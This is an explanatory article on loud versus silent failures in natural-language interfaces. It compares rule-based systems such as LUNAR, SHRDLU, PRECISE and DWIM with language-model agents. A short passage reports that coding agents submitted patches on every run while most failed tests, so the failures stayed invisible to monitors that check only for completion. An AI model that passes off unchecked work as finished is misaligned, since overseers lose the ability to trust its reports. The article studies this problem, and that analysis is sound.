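# Loud and Silent Failures: How Rule-Based Interfaces and Language Models Misunderstand Requests

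## What makes a misunderstanding loud or silent?

A natural-language interface is a program that takes a request in ordinary language and tries to do what the person asked, such as search a database, book a room, write software or run errands on a computer. All such programs sometimes misunderstand a request. A failure is *loud* when an error, a refusal or a question alerts the user or overseer to it before anyone relies on the result. The user can then try again. A failure is *silent* when the output looks like success to whatever check is in place, as when the program returns a finished piece of work that answers a different request.

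Older interfaces were mostly rule-based, meaning they interpreted requests with grammars, patterns or dictionaries that programmers wrote by hand. Their central component was usually a parser, which maps a sentence to a formal structure, such as a database query or a command with its arguments. A hand-written grammar covers a definite set of sentences, and the parser reports that no structure fits when a sentence falls outside that set.

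A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions. It computes a probable continuation for almost any string of words, without checking the words against a list of acceptable sentences. A refusal or a question is one of the continuations it can produce. An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls, such as running commands or editing files, using the result of each call to help choose the next. Because an agent "books, transfers, writes, and deletes" (Kraishan, 2026, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*), its mistakes affect things outside the conversation.

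### Misreadings, wrong facts and botched work

Suppose someone types "send Sam the latest draft" to an assistant that can use email. The assistant might send it to the wrong Sam, or pick the most recently edited file when the person meant the version the team last agreed on. Either mistake is a *misreading*, in which the assistant settles on a meaning the person did not intend. The assistant can also understand the request correctly and still fail. It might use an address that Sam gave up last year, which is a factual error, or send the email without the attachment, which is an error of execution.

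All of these can end with the same confirmation message, which is one reason people confuse them, but they need different remedies. For example, an up-to-date address book corrects a wrong address but doesn't prevent the system from choosing the wrong Sam.

Published taxonomies more or less separate these kinds of error. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has separate categories for misinterpreting what the user fundamentally wanted, misunderstanding what a tool does, and fabricating facts or intermediate results. It also allows one plan to have several of these errors, which seems right, since a misreading early in a task often causes others. The word "hallucination" is less helpful. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it both to factuality errors, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the internet, and to faithfulness errors, in which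 the output departs from the prompt or the material supplied with it. Only some faithfulness errors are misreadings, because a model can correctly understand a request for a summary and still include something that the document does not contain.

### Non-understanding and misunderstanding

Researchers who study dialogue drew the most useful line well before language models existed. Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, say that a hearer has *not understood* when she fails to find any complete and unique interpretation of what the speaker said. She may have found no interpretation at all, or she may have found several and be unable to choose. Either way she is aware of it. In a *misunderstanding* she arrives at an interpretation that she believes to be complete and correct, and it is not the one the speaker intended. At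 least at first, she is not aware of anything wrong. (They add in a footnote that a *misconception* is something else again, an error in what a person already believed before the conversation. That corresponds to the wrong address above.)

Some misunderstandings become apparent later. The hearer may find that the speaker's next remark makes sense only if she reinterprets an earlier one, or the speaker may see from her reply that she misunderstood him. In other cases, neither of them ever notices, and they continue the conversation with different understandings of what was said.

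Under this definition, an ambiguous request leads to a non-understanding only if the hearer notices both possible readings and cannot decide between them. A program that takes the first reading it finds does not look for a second. If the first reading is wrong, the program cannot report the problem, although it could have reported the ambiguity if it had found both readings.

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, applied the distinction to RoomLine, a telephone system for reserving conference rooms, and counted both kinds of error. A non-understanding meant that RoomLine obtained no interpretation of what the caller said, and a misunderstanding meant that it obtained an incorrect one. A program can detect when its parser returns nothing and respond, which takes the place of a human hearer's awareness. RoomLine's grammar did not cover "erase reservation", for example,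 although "cancel reservation" or "delete reservation" would have worked. But the speech recogniser might turn "Thursday morning" into "Friday morning", which the parser would accept as a valid request.

In one experiment with 46 callers, a system with a hand-written grammar produced wrong interpretations nearly as often as it produced none. Of 8,278 turns, 13.5% were misunderstandings and 17.0% were non-understandings. These rates are a poor guide to typed interfaces, because speech recognition caused most of both (77% of the misunderstandings and 62% of the non-understandings, in the half of the experiment where causes were traced).

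Non-understandings are usually loud and misunderstandings usually silent, but there are exceptions. A program that finds no interpretation can still fail silently, for instance by filling in a default value. Bohus and Rudnicky also describe an earlier experiment by Skantze in which people secretly stood in for the machine. When these people failed to understand a caller, they often asked a different question about the task instead of saying so, which generally helped them recover faster.

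A silent misunderstanding becomes loud as soon as the user learns how the system interpreted the request and objects. RoomLine callers objected with remarks like "You got the wrong day!", but RoomLine had no function to handle them, so a misunderstanding that the caller had caught could lead directly to a non-understanding.

Designers have a few standard ways to alert the user to a possible misunderstanding in time to correct it. *Abstention* is declining to answer or act, which includes saying that the request is unclear. A *clarifying question* asks the user to choose between possible meanings before the program acts. A *read-back* restates the program's interpretation in plain language so that the user can correct it. Of these, only a read-back can expose a misunderstanding that the program has no sign of, but it depends entirely on the user's attention.

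### How the check matters

Whether a failure is loud depends on who or what is checking as well as on the failure itself. Coding agents give the clearest example. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave agents real bug reports and recorded whether each run submitted a patch (a proposed change to the code) and whether the patch passed the project's tests. GPT-5 submitted a patch on all 250 of its runs, and 44% of the runs passed. The roughly 140 failures are all silent to a monitor that checks only whether a patch was submitted, but loud when the tests are run. Mehta considers the weaker check because operators outside a benchmark rarely have a trustworthy test for each fix, so they tend to watch for completion.

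Engineers who run large computer systems met this problem earlier. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a server whose request-handling module is stuck while its heartbeat module, which sends a regular "still alive" signal, keeps running. The failure detector relies on heartbeats, so it reports that the server is healthy even though a customer waiting for a reply gets none. The paper calls this mismatch *differential observability*, and defines a gray failure as one in which at least one application using the system detects that it is unhealthy while the system's own observer reports that it is healthy.

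Their scheme only partly applies to misread requests. It counts no failure when neither the application nor the observer sees a problem. That is reasonable enough for a slow or stuck server, since a fault that affects nobody can wait. It seems wrong for a misread request, because a manager who acts on the answer to a question she did not ask has suffered a failure, even if neither she nor any monitor ever finds out. So a silent failure has to be judged by what the person meant, rather than by what any observer detects.

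A stronger check makes more failures loud, as the test suite did for Mehta's, but it can still leave others silent. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined agent-written code that could pass ordinary unit tests while remaining insecure. It confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 execution traces from seven agent frameworks. The tasks came from security datasets, so this rate doesn't show how often tests miss problems in general.

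People are checks too, and sometimes the best ones available. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incidents in a working agent system. Thousands of automated tests and hundreds of other checks kept 87% of incidents from recurring but prevented no new kinds. The most effective detector was a human reading the output. The paper covers only one system, and its failures included many kinds besides misreading.

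The agent also observes the tools it calls, and whether their failures are loud or silent depends on the observer there too. Kraishan uses "loud" and "quiet" more narrowly, for whether a tool returns an explicit error message. In 1,920 trials with six models, he made tools fail on purpose, either with an error message, such as a timeout, or by returning a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with only a wrong value. The second figure somewhat overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the experiment had broken nothing (partly because the test environments produce some genuine errors of their own). The experiment tested faulty tools, not misread requests. A misread request gives an agent even less to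 go on, because the tools work and return correct values, but for a different task.

### Counting the outcomes

To compare systems one has to count silent failures separately from the rest. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, an experiment with small models that take pizza orders, assign every genuine request to exactly one of four outcomes:

- **Correct** (*A*): the output matches what the person asked for.
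- **Silent error** (*S*): the output is well-formed and wrong, and the caller (the program or person that receives the output) cannot detect it.
- **Unparseable** (*D*-parse): the output does not form a valid structure, so the caller can reject it.
- **Refused** (*D*-refuse): the system declines a request that it should have carried out.

As shares of all requests these add up to one:

*A* + *S* + *D*-parse + *D*-refuse = 1

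*S* is the *silent error rate*. Accuracy, the usual headline figure, is *A* alone, so it does not separate failures the caller can see from those the caller cannot. The scheme has no separate category for clarifying questions. They fit best under refusal, since the system has not yet acted, although answering a question usually takes the user less effort than starting again.

An invented example shows how much the division can matter. Two systems each receive the same 1,000 requests, and neither produces anything unparseable.

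| Invented figures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 690 | 930 |
| Refused | 300 | 5 |
| Silently wrong | 10 | 65 |
| Answers given | 700 | 995 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 1.4% | 6.5% |

System B is far more accurate than system A, at 93% against 69%, and most people would rather use it. But about 1 in 15 of system B's answers is wrong, compared with about 1 in 70 of system A's, and nothing distinguishes system B's 65 wrong answers from its 930 right ones.

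Which system is better depends on how much worse a silent error is than a refusal. Suppose a refusal carries a penalty of 1, a silent error a penalty of *c*, and a correct answer no penalty. System A's total penalty is then 300 + 10*c* and system B's is 5 + 65*c*. B makes 295 fewer refusals but 55 more silent errors, so it is better when 55*c* is less than 295, or *c* is below about 5.4. That is probably a good trade for restaurant suggestions, but probably not for payments.

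At least one measured value can be compared with the 5.4. Bohus and Rudnicky fitted a logistic regression to 205 RoomLine sessions to predict success at the caller's task from the frequency of each kind of error. The coefficient was -7.41 for non-understandings and -16.62 for misunderstandings, so a misunderstanding did 2.24 times as much damage. At that ratio, the total damage would be about 322 for system A and 151 for system B, making B much better. The ratio may not apply elsewhere, because it measures damage to the success of a short telephone call in which callers could hear what the system had understood and sometimes protested. A wrong answer that nobody questions until after the money has moved could plausibly do much more damage than five refusals.

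Systems A and B might even be the same program with different rejection thresholds. RoomLine gave each interpretation a confidence score and rejected any that scored below a threshold, which turned some would-be misunderstandings into requests to try again. In the sessions analysed, this raised non-understandings from 10.1% of turns to 17.2%. About 40% of the rejections, or 2.9% of all turns, threw away a correct interpretation. The rest, a little over 4% of turns, were errors that the threshold had made loud. Using the 2.24 ratio, and counting one non-understanding as one unit of harm, each misunderstanding caught saved 1.24 units. The threshold was therefore worth using, since it saved about 5 units per hundred turns and lost about 3 to false rejections. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which varies even within one conversation. For that reason, *A principled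 approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) estimated the harms from data and set a separate threshold for each state of the dialogue.

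## What did rule-based interfaces do when they did not understand?

Rule-based interfaces usually rejected requests they did not understand, because without a structure from the parser, they had nothing to turn into a query or a command. Some could also report what had gone wrong, but a rejection often gave users little information about the problem.

LUNAR answered questions about chemical analyses of moon rocks in the early 1970s. Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990), in *Natural language interfaces to databases*, describe it as the first major landmark among database interfaces. Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995), in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, use a toy grammar in LUNAR's style to explain how such systems worked. They describe the grammar as over-simplistic, but it is small enough to follow by hand.

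### One question, from words to query

The toy grammar consists of a few rules and some lists of words:

- A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
- A noun phrase is a determiner followed by a noun.
- A verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun.
- The determiners are "what" and "which". The nouns are "rock", "specimen", "magnesium", "radiation" and "light". The verbs are "contains" and "emits".

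Suppose the user types "which rock contains magnesium". The parser finds "which" among the determiners and "rock" among the nouns, and joins them into a noun phrase. It joins "contains" and "magnesium" into a verb phrase in the same way. The two phrases make a sentence and no words remain, so the parse succeeds. The parser produces a tree with the sentence at the top, the two phrases below it and the four words at the bottom.

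A second set of rules translates the tree into a query, starting from the words. "Which" becomes `for_every X`, where X is a variable, and "rock" becomes `(is_rock X)`. The translation of the noun phrase is simply these two in order. For the verb phrase, the rule puts X between the verb and its noun, which gives `(contains X magnesium)`. The rule for a whole sentence joins the two phrases and adds an instruction to print the result:

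`(for_every X (is_rock X) (contains X magnesium) ; (printout X))`

The database system then goes through everything it has recorded as a rock, checks whether each one contains magnesium, and prints those that do.

An English speaker would treat "which rocks contain magnesium" as much the same question. The parser accepts "which" and then needs one of the five nouns, but "rocks" is not on the list. The grammar has no other way to continue a sentence that starts with "which", so there is no tree. The translation rules work only on trees, so they never run, and the database receives no query. Other ways of asking the question fail at different points:

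| Question | Where the parser stops |
|---|---|
| which rocks contain magnesium | at "rocks", which is not one of the five nouns |
| which rock has magnesium | at "has", which is not one of the two verbs |
| which rock contains some magnesium | at "some", because a noun must follow the verb |
| is there magnesium in any rock | at "is", because a sentence must start with "what" or "which" |

A programmer could add "rocks", "contain" and "has" to the lists in about a minute. The last question, like many others, would need new rules for building sentences.

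The grammar accepts 100 sentences (2 determiners × 5 nouns × 2 verbs × 5 nouns), and some of them are nonsense, such as "which light emits rock". A question about rocks that contain light would also parse, and the query would presumably return nothing, which a user might mistake for a finding about rocks. Some designers avoided this with *semantic grammars*, whose categories are things like substances and kinds of radiation instead of nouns and verbs. In the example from Androutsopoulos and colleagues, only a substance can follow "contains", so the parser rejects "contains light". But programmers had to write a new grammar for every new subject.

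### SHRDLU's replies

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT, could draw on much more than a grammar. It carried out typed commands in a simulated scene with a robot arm, a table, a box, and toy blocks and pyramids, and it answered questions about what it had done. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) hoped for computers that would ask for more information before acting on unclear instructions. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a sample dialogue of 44 typed lines with his comments, and several of SHRDLU's replies come close to such requests for information.

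SHRDLU stopped as soon as it reached an unknown word. When the user started to ask about "a steeple", it interrupted to report that the word was unknown. The user fixed this with one extra line, which defined a steeple as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program added the definition to its dictionary. It could then report that the scene contained no steeples, and build one when the user asked.

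The program could also detect an unclear reference. When the user typed "grasp the pyramid" and there were three pyramids, it only reported that it did not understand which one the user meant. It treated a phrase beginning with "the" as referring to a specific object, and it could search its records of the scene for matches. The same kind of search helped it choose between readings. Given "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the parser first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object. No such object existed, so it went back and took "the blue pyramid" as the thing to move and "on the block in the box" as the destination.

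Sometimes SHRDLU found more than one meaning and asked the user to choose. When the user asked how many things were on top of green cubes, it displayed two numbered choices, because "on top of" could mean directly on the surface or anywhere above. One line earlier, it had interpreted the same phrase without asking because the context made the meaning clear.

In other cases SHRDLU guessed. In one early command, "it" could have referred to either of two blocks. The program stated which block it assumed the user meant and carried out the command without waiting for confirmation. Three lines after it had rejected "the pyramid", it accepted the same words in a new question, assuming they now meant the pyramid it had just mentioned. It did not state this assumption. The guess was reasonable, but a wrong guess of this kind would have been a silent failure.

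Winograd also made the program check whether a question presupposed something false. When the user asked why it had dropped a block it had never dropped, it replied that it could not explain a non-existent event.

These replies are specific because the program's world was so small that it had complete information about where everything was and could compare a request with all the relevant facts. Some of its other replies were much less helpful. It answered "I don't know" when the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, because the scene contained no example and the program could not examine its own code to find out. When the user told it to stack two pyramids, it tried, failed and printed "I can't" without giving a reason. The dialogue is a demonstration of features, so it is not evidence of how often SHRDLU would have helped ordinary users with specific replies.

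### Why a rejection told users so little

Users of database interfaces often had trouble working out what a rejection meant. Androutsopoulos and colleagues give the example of Masque, an experimental interface that could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but not the same question without the second "bordering". A user who saw the first question succeed would naturally expect Masque to handle "and" in general. They suggest that the opposite mistake was also common. A user whose question failed might assume that the system could not answer others of similar difficulty, even when it could.

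Rule-based interfaces rejected questions for two reasons. In a *linguistic* failure, the system could have answered the question but did not cover the user's phrasing. In a *conceptual* failure, the system had no concept of the thing the user was asking about. If it had no concept of a salary, for example, no rewording of a question about salaries would help, but users often kept rewording because they blamed the system's English. If the phrasing was the problem, one more attempt might have worked, but users sometimes gave up because they did not realise this. Both failures were loud, but users still could not tell whether to try again.

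The survey gives no figures for how often this happened. Androutsopoulos and colleagues worked mainly from published documents and describe these problems as frequent complaints in the literature.

Some systems displayed a diagnostic message, for instance that a word was unknown, that the syntax was too complex or that the database had no relevant information. A program can easily report an unknown word, but determining whether the database also lacks the concept is much harder. If "salary" is not in the dictionary, the database might hold no salaries, or it might hold them in a column called "pay".

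A system can give a better explanation when its designers describe the subject in more detail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues imagine a business database that records salaries for employees but not for clients. Masque used a hierarchy of types, in which employees and clients might both be persons but neither is a subtype of the other. The designers can specify that a salary must belong to an employee. "What is the salary of each client?" then parses correctly, but its logical form requires the same person to be both a client and an employee. The system can detect this conflict and report it to the user. Without the hierarchy, it would run the query and find nothing.

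Other designers tried to prevent rejections. NLMenu had users build their questions by choosing words and phrases from menus. After each choice, it displayed only the options that its grammar allowed next. Users could therefore enter only questions that the system could handle, and could learn what it covered by browsing. But searching the menus could become tedious for long questions.

### PRECISE and its guarantee

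Researchers at the University of Washington built PRECISE, a database interface that let users type freely but answered only under strict conditions. In *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003) compare an unreliable interface to a mouse that usually responds to a click but occasionally sends the user to a random location. They thought a system could reasonably admit that it did not understand and try to clarify, but that wrong answers would destroy users' trust.

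The conditions concern how the words of a question match the parts of a database, which are its tables, its columns and the values in those columns. A *token* is a word or set of words that matches one of these parts. Leaving aside words such as "the", which the program ignores, PRECISE can answer a question if there is some way to divide it into tokens such that:

1. Every word belongs to exactly one token, no token occurs twice, and at least one token is a question word such as "what" or "where".
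2. Each token matches a different part of the database.
3. Each token that names a column goes with its own value from that column, and the two are grammatically connected in the sentence.
4. Each value belongs to some column, although the user need not name the column. ("French restaurants" is fine without the word "cuisine".)
5. Each token that names a table is grammatically connected to a column or value from that table.

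Popescu and colleagues call such questions *semantically tractable*. This is their simplified definition, and the program also handled some repeated tokens, negation and other complications.

The main example is "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", asked of a table of jobs with columns for description, platform and company. "HP" could be a company or a platform. PRECISE's dictionary, or lexicon, lists "system" as a synonym for "platform". If HP were the platform, "Unix" would have no column, because the matching can use each column only once. So HP must be the company, and PRECISE produces a query for the descriptions of jobs whose company is HP and whose platform is Unix. The program finds such matches by working out how to send as much flow as possible through a network. The right reading carries three units of flow, one each for "what", "HP" and "Unix", while the wrong one carries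 two.

Popescu and colleagues prove that, for semantically tractable questions, PRECISE is *sound* (it returns only interpretations that meet the conditions) and *complete* (it returns all of them). Completeness allows PRECISE to detect ambiguous questions. "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?" could refer to the job title "systems analyst", or to the title "analyst" in the area "systems". PRECISE finds both interpretations and, because they lead to different queries, asks the user to choose. If no interpretation meets the conditions, it rejects the question and asks for a paraphrase.

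The proof takes the lexicon and the grammatical connections between tokens as given. PRECISE built its lexicon automatically from the names in the database and a general-purpose list of synonyms. If the lexicon lacks the sense of a word that the user meant but includes another, an interpretation can meet every condition and still be wrong. The grammatical connections came from a separate statistical parser, which could make mistakes. Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues later used light retraining to overcome parsing errors (*Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*), so the parser's connections were evidently not always correct.

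Popescu and colleagues tested PRECISE on databases about restaurants, jobs and geography, each with several hundred questions that another research group had collected. PRECISE answered 97% of the restaurant questions, 88% of the job questions and 77.5% of the geography questions, and every query it produced matched the one an expert had written by hand. It also made no errors on a new set of 70 questions per database from graduate students, whereas the precision of another system, which learned from examples, fell by 5.6% on average. That system and a Microsoft product both ignored the parts of questions they could not parse and answered anyway.

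That is strong evidence that refusing uncertain questions can keep silent errors rare, at least for simple questions to small databases. It does not prove that the error rate was zero, since finding no errors in 300 answers, for example, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. PRECISE's rejections could also still be uninformative. It rejected a geography question about the population density of major US cities and asked for a paraphrase, but no paraphrase could have worked because the database had densities only for states.

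### Dijkstra's argument and the commercial record

Some computer scientists thought it was a mistake to want natural-language interfaces. Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, argued that the restrictions of formal notation are an advantage. Machine code had almost no redundancy, so it gave little protection against slips. In high-level programming languages, many silly mistakes produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. He thought formal notation has a few simple rules that exclude all sorts of nonsense, while ordinary language makes it easy to say things whose nonsense is not obvious. He also doubted that natural language would save people any work, since changing an interface can create more work for both the person and the machine.

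Dijkstra knew that not everyone appreciated the protection. He complained that "some people found error messages they couldn't ignore more annoying than wrong results".

Dijkstra's argument works better for programming languages than for a grammar like LUNAR's. "Which rocks contain magnesium" makes sense, but the toy grammar rejects it and accepts "which light emits rock". Androutsopoulos and colleagues point out that a formal query language usually has a well-documented syntax, and that any query that follows it will get an answer. People who typed English had no such documentation to consult when the system rejected their questions. Formal notation also prevents only some mistakes. Dijkstra described the computer as perfectly capable of carrying out nonsensical instructions, and a person can write a query correctly and still ask for the wrong thing.

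The natural reply to Dijkstra is that error messages protect nobody if people stop using the program that produces them. Commercial history gives this some support. In 1985 the firm Ovum predicted that by 1987 a natural-language interface should be a standard option for users of database software. Several products reached the market, including Intellect, Parlance and Symantec's Q&A, and some of their makers may have done well. But IBM's LanguageAccess was no longer on sale after October 1992. In 1995 Androutsopoulos and colleagues wrote that these interfaces were not widely used and that people still saw them as research or exotic systems.

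It is less clear that rejections were the reason. Androutsopoulos and colleagues say the probable causes were the success of graphical and form-based alternatives and the intrinsic problems of natural-language interfaces. Those problems included long and tedious configuration as well as users' difficulty in learning what a system covered. They describe an experiment in which 55 people, from novices to programmers, used the query language SQL, a graphical interface and a natural-language interface after some training. None was best overall, but the natural-language interface seemed to do better on queries that combined many tables or differed from those in the training. So people could evidently use these systems after training.

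Companies mostly promoted natural-language interfaces to infrequent users who had no time to learn a query language. Copestake and Sparck Jones thought it unreasonable to expect these people to explore what an interface could do, and warned that users would need a lot of training, patience or both if its coverage was limited or uneven. The competing forms and menus accepted a narrow range of inputs that users could see in advance, which is closer to what Dijkstra wanted than to free conversation. In 1990, Copestake and Sparck Jones judged adventure games the most successful application of natural-language interfaces, because working out which commands the program will accept is part of the puzzle.

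## When did rule-based systems fail silently?

A rule-based program rejects a request only if its rules exclude it, and some early database interfaces had rules that excluded very little. These interfaces used *pattern matching*, looking for a few words in a certain order and ignoring the rest of the sentence. Androutsopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with two rules for a table of countries. If a request contains "capital" followed by the name of a country, the program prints that country's capital. If it contains "capital" followed by the word "country", the program prints every country with its capital.

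These rules can handle "Capital and country please", which most grammars would reject. They even work for "Is it true that the capital of each country is Athens?", because the full list shows that the answer is no. But the first rule would also answer "Rome" to "What was the capital of Italy in 1866?", although the capital was then Florence.

The survey repeats a real case from Ovum's 1985 report. A user typed "titles of employees in los angeles." and a pattern-matching interface listed the state where each employee worked. It had matched "in" to IN, the postal code for Indiana, and treated the question as one about employees and states. The program detected no error. Someone who wanted job titles and got a list of states would probably notice at once, but wrong answers of the right type are harder for users to spot.

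### Sentences with two readings

A full grammar easily produces wrong answers of that type, because many ordinary sentences have more than one parse. Suppose a user asks for an employee "hired by a recruiter whose salary is greater than $3,000". The salary could belong to either person. A system called Pre attached such clauses to the nearest available noun, which here is the recruiter. A user who meant the employee's salary would still get a list of employees, with no sign that Pre had applied the condition to the recruiter's salary instead.

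The word "and" causes similar trouble. Taken literally, "List all applicants who live in California and Arizona" means people who live in both states, and there are normally none. An interface called Eufid detected cases where "and" could not mean "both" and changed it to "or". That doesn't help with "Which minority and female applicants know Fortran?", which could mean women who belong to a minority or everyone in either group. Both readings produce a plausible list of names.

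Words such as "every" and "some" create an ambiguity of *scope*. "Has every student taken some course?" can mean either of these:

1. ∀ student ∃ course: taken(student, course). Each student has taken at least one course, possibly a different one.
2. ∃ course ∀ student: taken(student, course). There is a single course that all the students have taken.

If Ann has taken only algebra and Ben only botany, the answer is "yes" on the first reading and "no" on the second. Some systems chose between readings by keeping the words in their original order, which gives the first reading here. Others assigned each word a numerical strength and gave the stronger one wider scope.

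Whenever the second reading is true, the first is true too. So if a program always chooses the first, its "no" is correct on either reading, and it can be wrong only when it answers "yes" to someone who meant a single shared course. That person can't tell from a one-word answer which question the program answered.

### Questions that assume something false

A program can also mislead a user when it chooses the right reading. Suppose someone asks "Do all managers earning more than 50,000 work in sales?" and no manager earns that much. In standard logic, the answer is "no" only if some manager earns more than 50,000 and works outside sales. No such manager exists, so the answer is "yes". The user would naturally conclude that some managers earn that much and that they work in sales.

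The commercial interface Loqui checked for false assumptions in users' questions. When a user asked "Does every person that works on 20 projects work on Hoscom?", it replied that there was no such person. *Robust, cooperative and transportable natural language front ends to databases* (Sparck Jones, 1988) describes a related method by Kaplan, which examined a question's assumptions after a search found nothing. One drawback was that the user might have to wait for a large search to finish before learning that the question was faulty.

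### DWIM and the guessed correction

Dijkstra valued error messages for the protection they gave, but the programmer Warren Teitelman found some of them absurd. In 1960 a FORTRAN compiler reported that he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70. He wondered why the compiler didn't accept the word and continue, since it had evidently recognized what he meant. In *History of Interlisp*, he compares the computer to a parent sending the programmer to his room for making a mistake.

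His solution was DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", an error corrector for a version of the programming language Lisp that later became Interlisp. He dates it to 1970, although Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968. Lisp normally stopped with an error when it reached an undefined name. With DWIM switched on, it instead searched a list of names suited to the context for the closest match. If that match differed only by something like two swapped letters or a doubled letter, DWIM made the correction, printed a message and continued. Otherwise, it asked the user to approve the match.

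DWIM therefore acted where the user would otherwise have seen an error. Users could choose a "trusting" mode, which made most corrections without asking, or a "cautious" mode, which asked first. But even in cautious mode, DWIM went ahead with most corrections if the user did not reply within a set time. Teitelman recalls that people would start a computation, go for coffee and return to find that DWIM had made several corrections and the computation had finished.

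In a note from October 1978, Teitelman wrote that DWIM had always corrected simple mistakes of upper and lower case in users' programs without asking for approval or notifying them. From then on, it would ask first.

A note in an Interlisp manual from Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, PARC, says that DWIM "almost never mistakenly corrects an error", and that a mistaken correction does no harm. The original error would have interrupted the user anyway, and the user can stop the computation, undo the change and make the right correction by hand. That seems a good argument if the user reads the message and recognises the mistake. The one exception the manual allows is a wrong correction that starts a destructive computation, so that the user loses information before being able to interrupt. The manual adds that this had not yet happened.

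Less serious miscorrections did happen. Sannella (1984) reported one in the bug report *DWIM tries to interpret type-in as edit commands*, rating it "annoying" and noting that it occurred every time.

The best-known story about DWIM comes from the Jargon File, a collection of programmers' slang and folklore, and FOLDOC's *DWIM* entry reproduces it. Teitelman had supposedly added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, where the editor ended the names of backup files with a dollar sign. A programmer typed `delete *$` to remove his backups, but he had none. DWIM reported that it had found no match and was assuming he meant `delete *`, then began deleting every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

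The evidence for this story is thin. The entry gives no date, no source and no name for the victim. Corderoy (2020) repeats the story in *V9 shell*, a post to a Unix mailing list, but only by quoting the Jargon File. The manual's statement that no such incident had occurred doesn't contradict the story, because the manual covers Interlisp and not the command interpreter. Teitelman's account makes the story somewhat more plausible. He says the spelling corrector also worked on editor commands and the names of files to load, and made close corrections without approval. The two commands in the story differ by one character. Something like it could well have happened, though people may have embellished the details in retelling it.

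Corderoy was replying in a discussion where Doug McIlroy, one of the developers of Unix, had written that "silent correction is a terrible idea". DWIM did report its guess in the Jargon File story, but it started deleting files at the same time, so the programmer could only limit the damage. Reporting a guess is enough when the user can undo the action, but a program should wait for confirmation before deleting files.

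### Accepting more than a program can interpret

Expert systems had a similar weakness. These programs applied rules collected from specialists to a narrow problem, such as diagnosing an infection. The computer scientist John McCarthy called such systems brittle, partly because "they usually do not recognize their own limitations" (quoted in Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, *CYC*, 1985).

If a vet used a program designed for human patients to assess a sick dog, every answer the vet entered could be valid, because a dog also has an age, a temperature and a list of symptoms. The program would apply its rules as usual and might recommend a treatment for a four-year-old child. A doctor would notice the problem, but the program has no rule for checking that the patient is human because its designers assumed it would be.

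Lenat and colleagues hoped to reduce this brittleness by building Cyc, a huge store of everyday knowledge that included basic facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. But the people who entered the knowledge had to interpret sentences too. The team found six possible meanings for the statement that grebes (a kind of water bird) have small wings. The intended meaning was that grebes have smaller wings relative to their bodies than typical aquatic birds do. Anyone who chose one of the other five could have stored a well-formed but false statement.

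The pattern matcher, DWIM and the expert system all failed silently because they accepted more input than they could reliably interpret. ELIZA, a conversation program from the 1960s, was the extreme case because it replied to anything the user typed.

This explanation fits ambiguous sentences less well, since the grammar does cover them. But a grammar that accepts more kinds of sentence usually allows two readings for more sentences. The toy grammar for moon rocks gives each of its 100 sentences exactly one parse. If a programmer extended it to accept phrases like "with a driving licence", the program would need a way to determine which noun each phrase described.

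Much of this tolerance was useful. Parlance, a commercial interface, accepted "whats reynolds departments name", and Ask, another system, changed "crago" to "cargo". Sparck Jones gives a harder example, in which someone asks a database of suppliers about "Jons". The user may have misspelled "Jones", or may believe there is a supplier called Jons, which the database does not contain. If the program corrects the name, a user who meant Jons gets accurate information about the wrong company. She thought the policy on automatic correction should depend on the setting, but that a conservative approach was safest and that the program should tell the user about any correction it made.

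### Read-backs and multiple answers

TQA, an interface to a town-planning database, restated users' questions to expose misreadings. It translated each question into an SQL query, then a separate module translated the query back into English and displayed the English version. Because the module worked from the finished query, an error at any earlier stage could show up in the English.

Sparck Jones gives an example from TQA's subject. The database describes pieces of land, so the question "What owners are in block B3?" has to become something like "What are the owners of properties in block B3?" Someone who wanted to know which owners *live* in block B3 could see from the new wording that the program had misunderstood. A read-back would also have exposed the Indiana mistake, since the user would have seen a request for employees' states.

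Ask used a smaller read-back for pronouns. When a user asked whether any ship had an unknown destination and then typed "What is it?", Ask repeated the question with "the ship whose destination is unknown" in place of "it" and answered *Saratoga*. It did not wait for the user's approval first, which is reasonable for a question that changes nothing in the database.

Sparck Jones called it an "adequate" solution to show users the query or a paraphrase of it, but she said this in passing and did not test how often users spot a wrong paraphrase. Even an attentive user would miss some errors:

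- **The paraphrase can be ambiguous too.** If the program restates its query as "Has every student taken some course?", the user still can't tell which reading it chose.
- **The same mistake can affect both translations.** Suppose a programmer has linked the word "salary" to a column that contains only bonuses. The program uses that column for the query, then translates it back as "salary", so the paraphrase looks right.
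- **The question itself can be mistaken.** A perfect paraphrase of the question about managers earning more than 50,000 still assumes that there are some.

The first and third of these apply just as much when a language model restates a request.

Parlance had another method, which was to answer both readings. When a user asked for the average salary of "blacks and hispanics", it printed one table with a separate average for each group and another with a single average for everyone:

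| Group | Average salary | People |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $42,481.81 | 11 |
| Hispanic | $45,230.00 | 10 |
| Both groups together | $43,790.47 | 21 |

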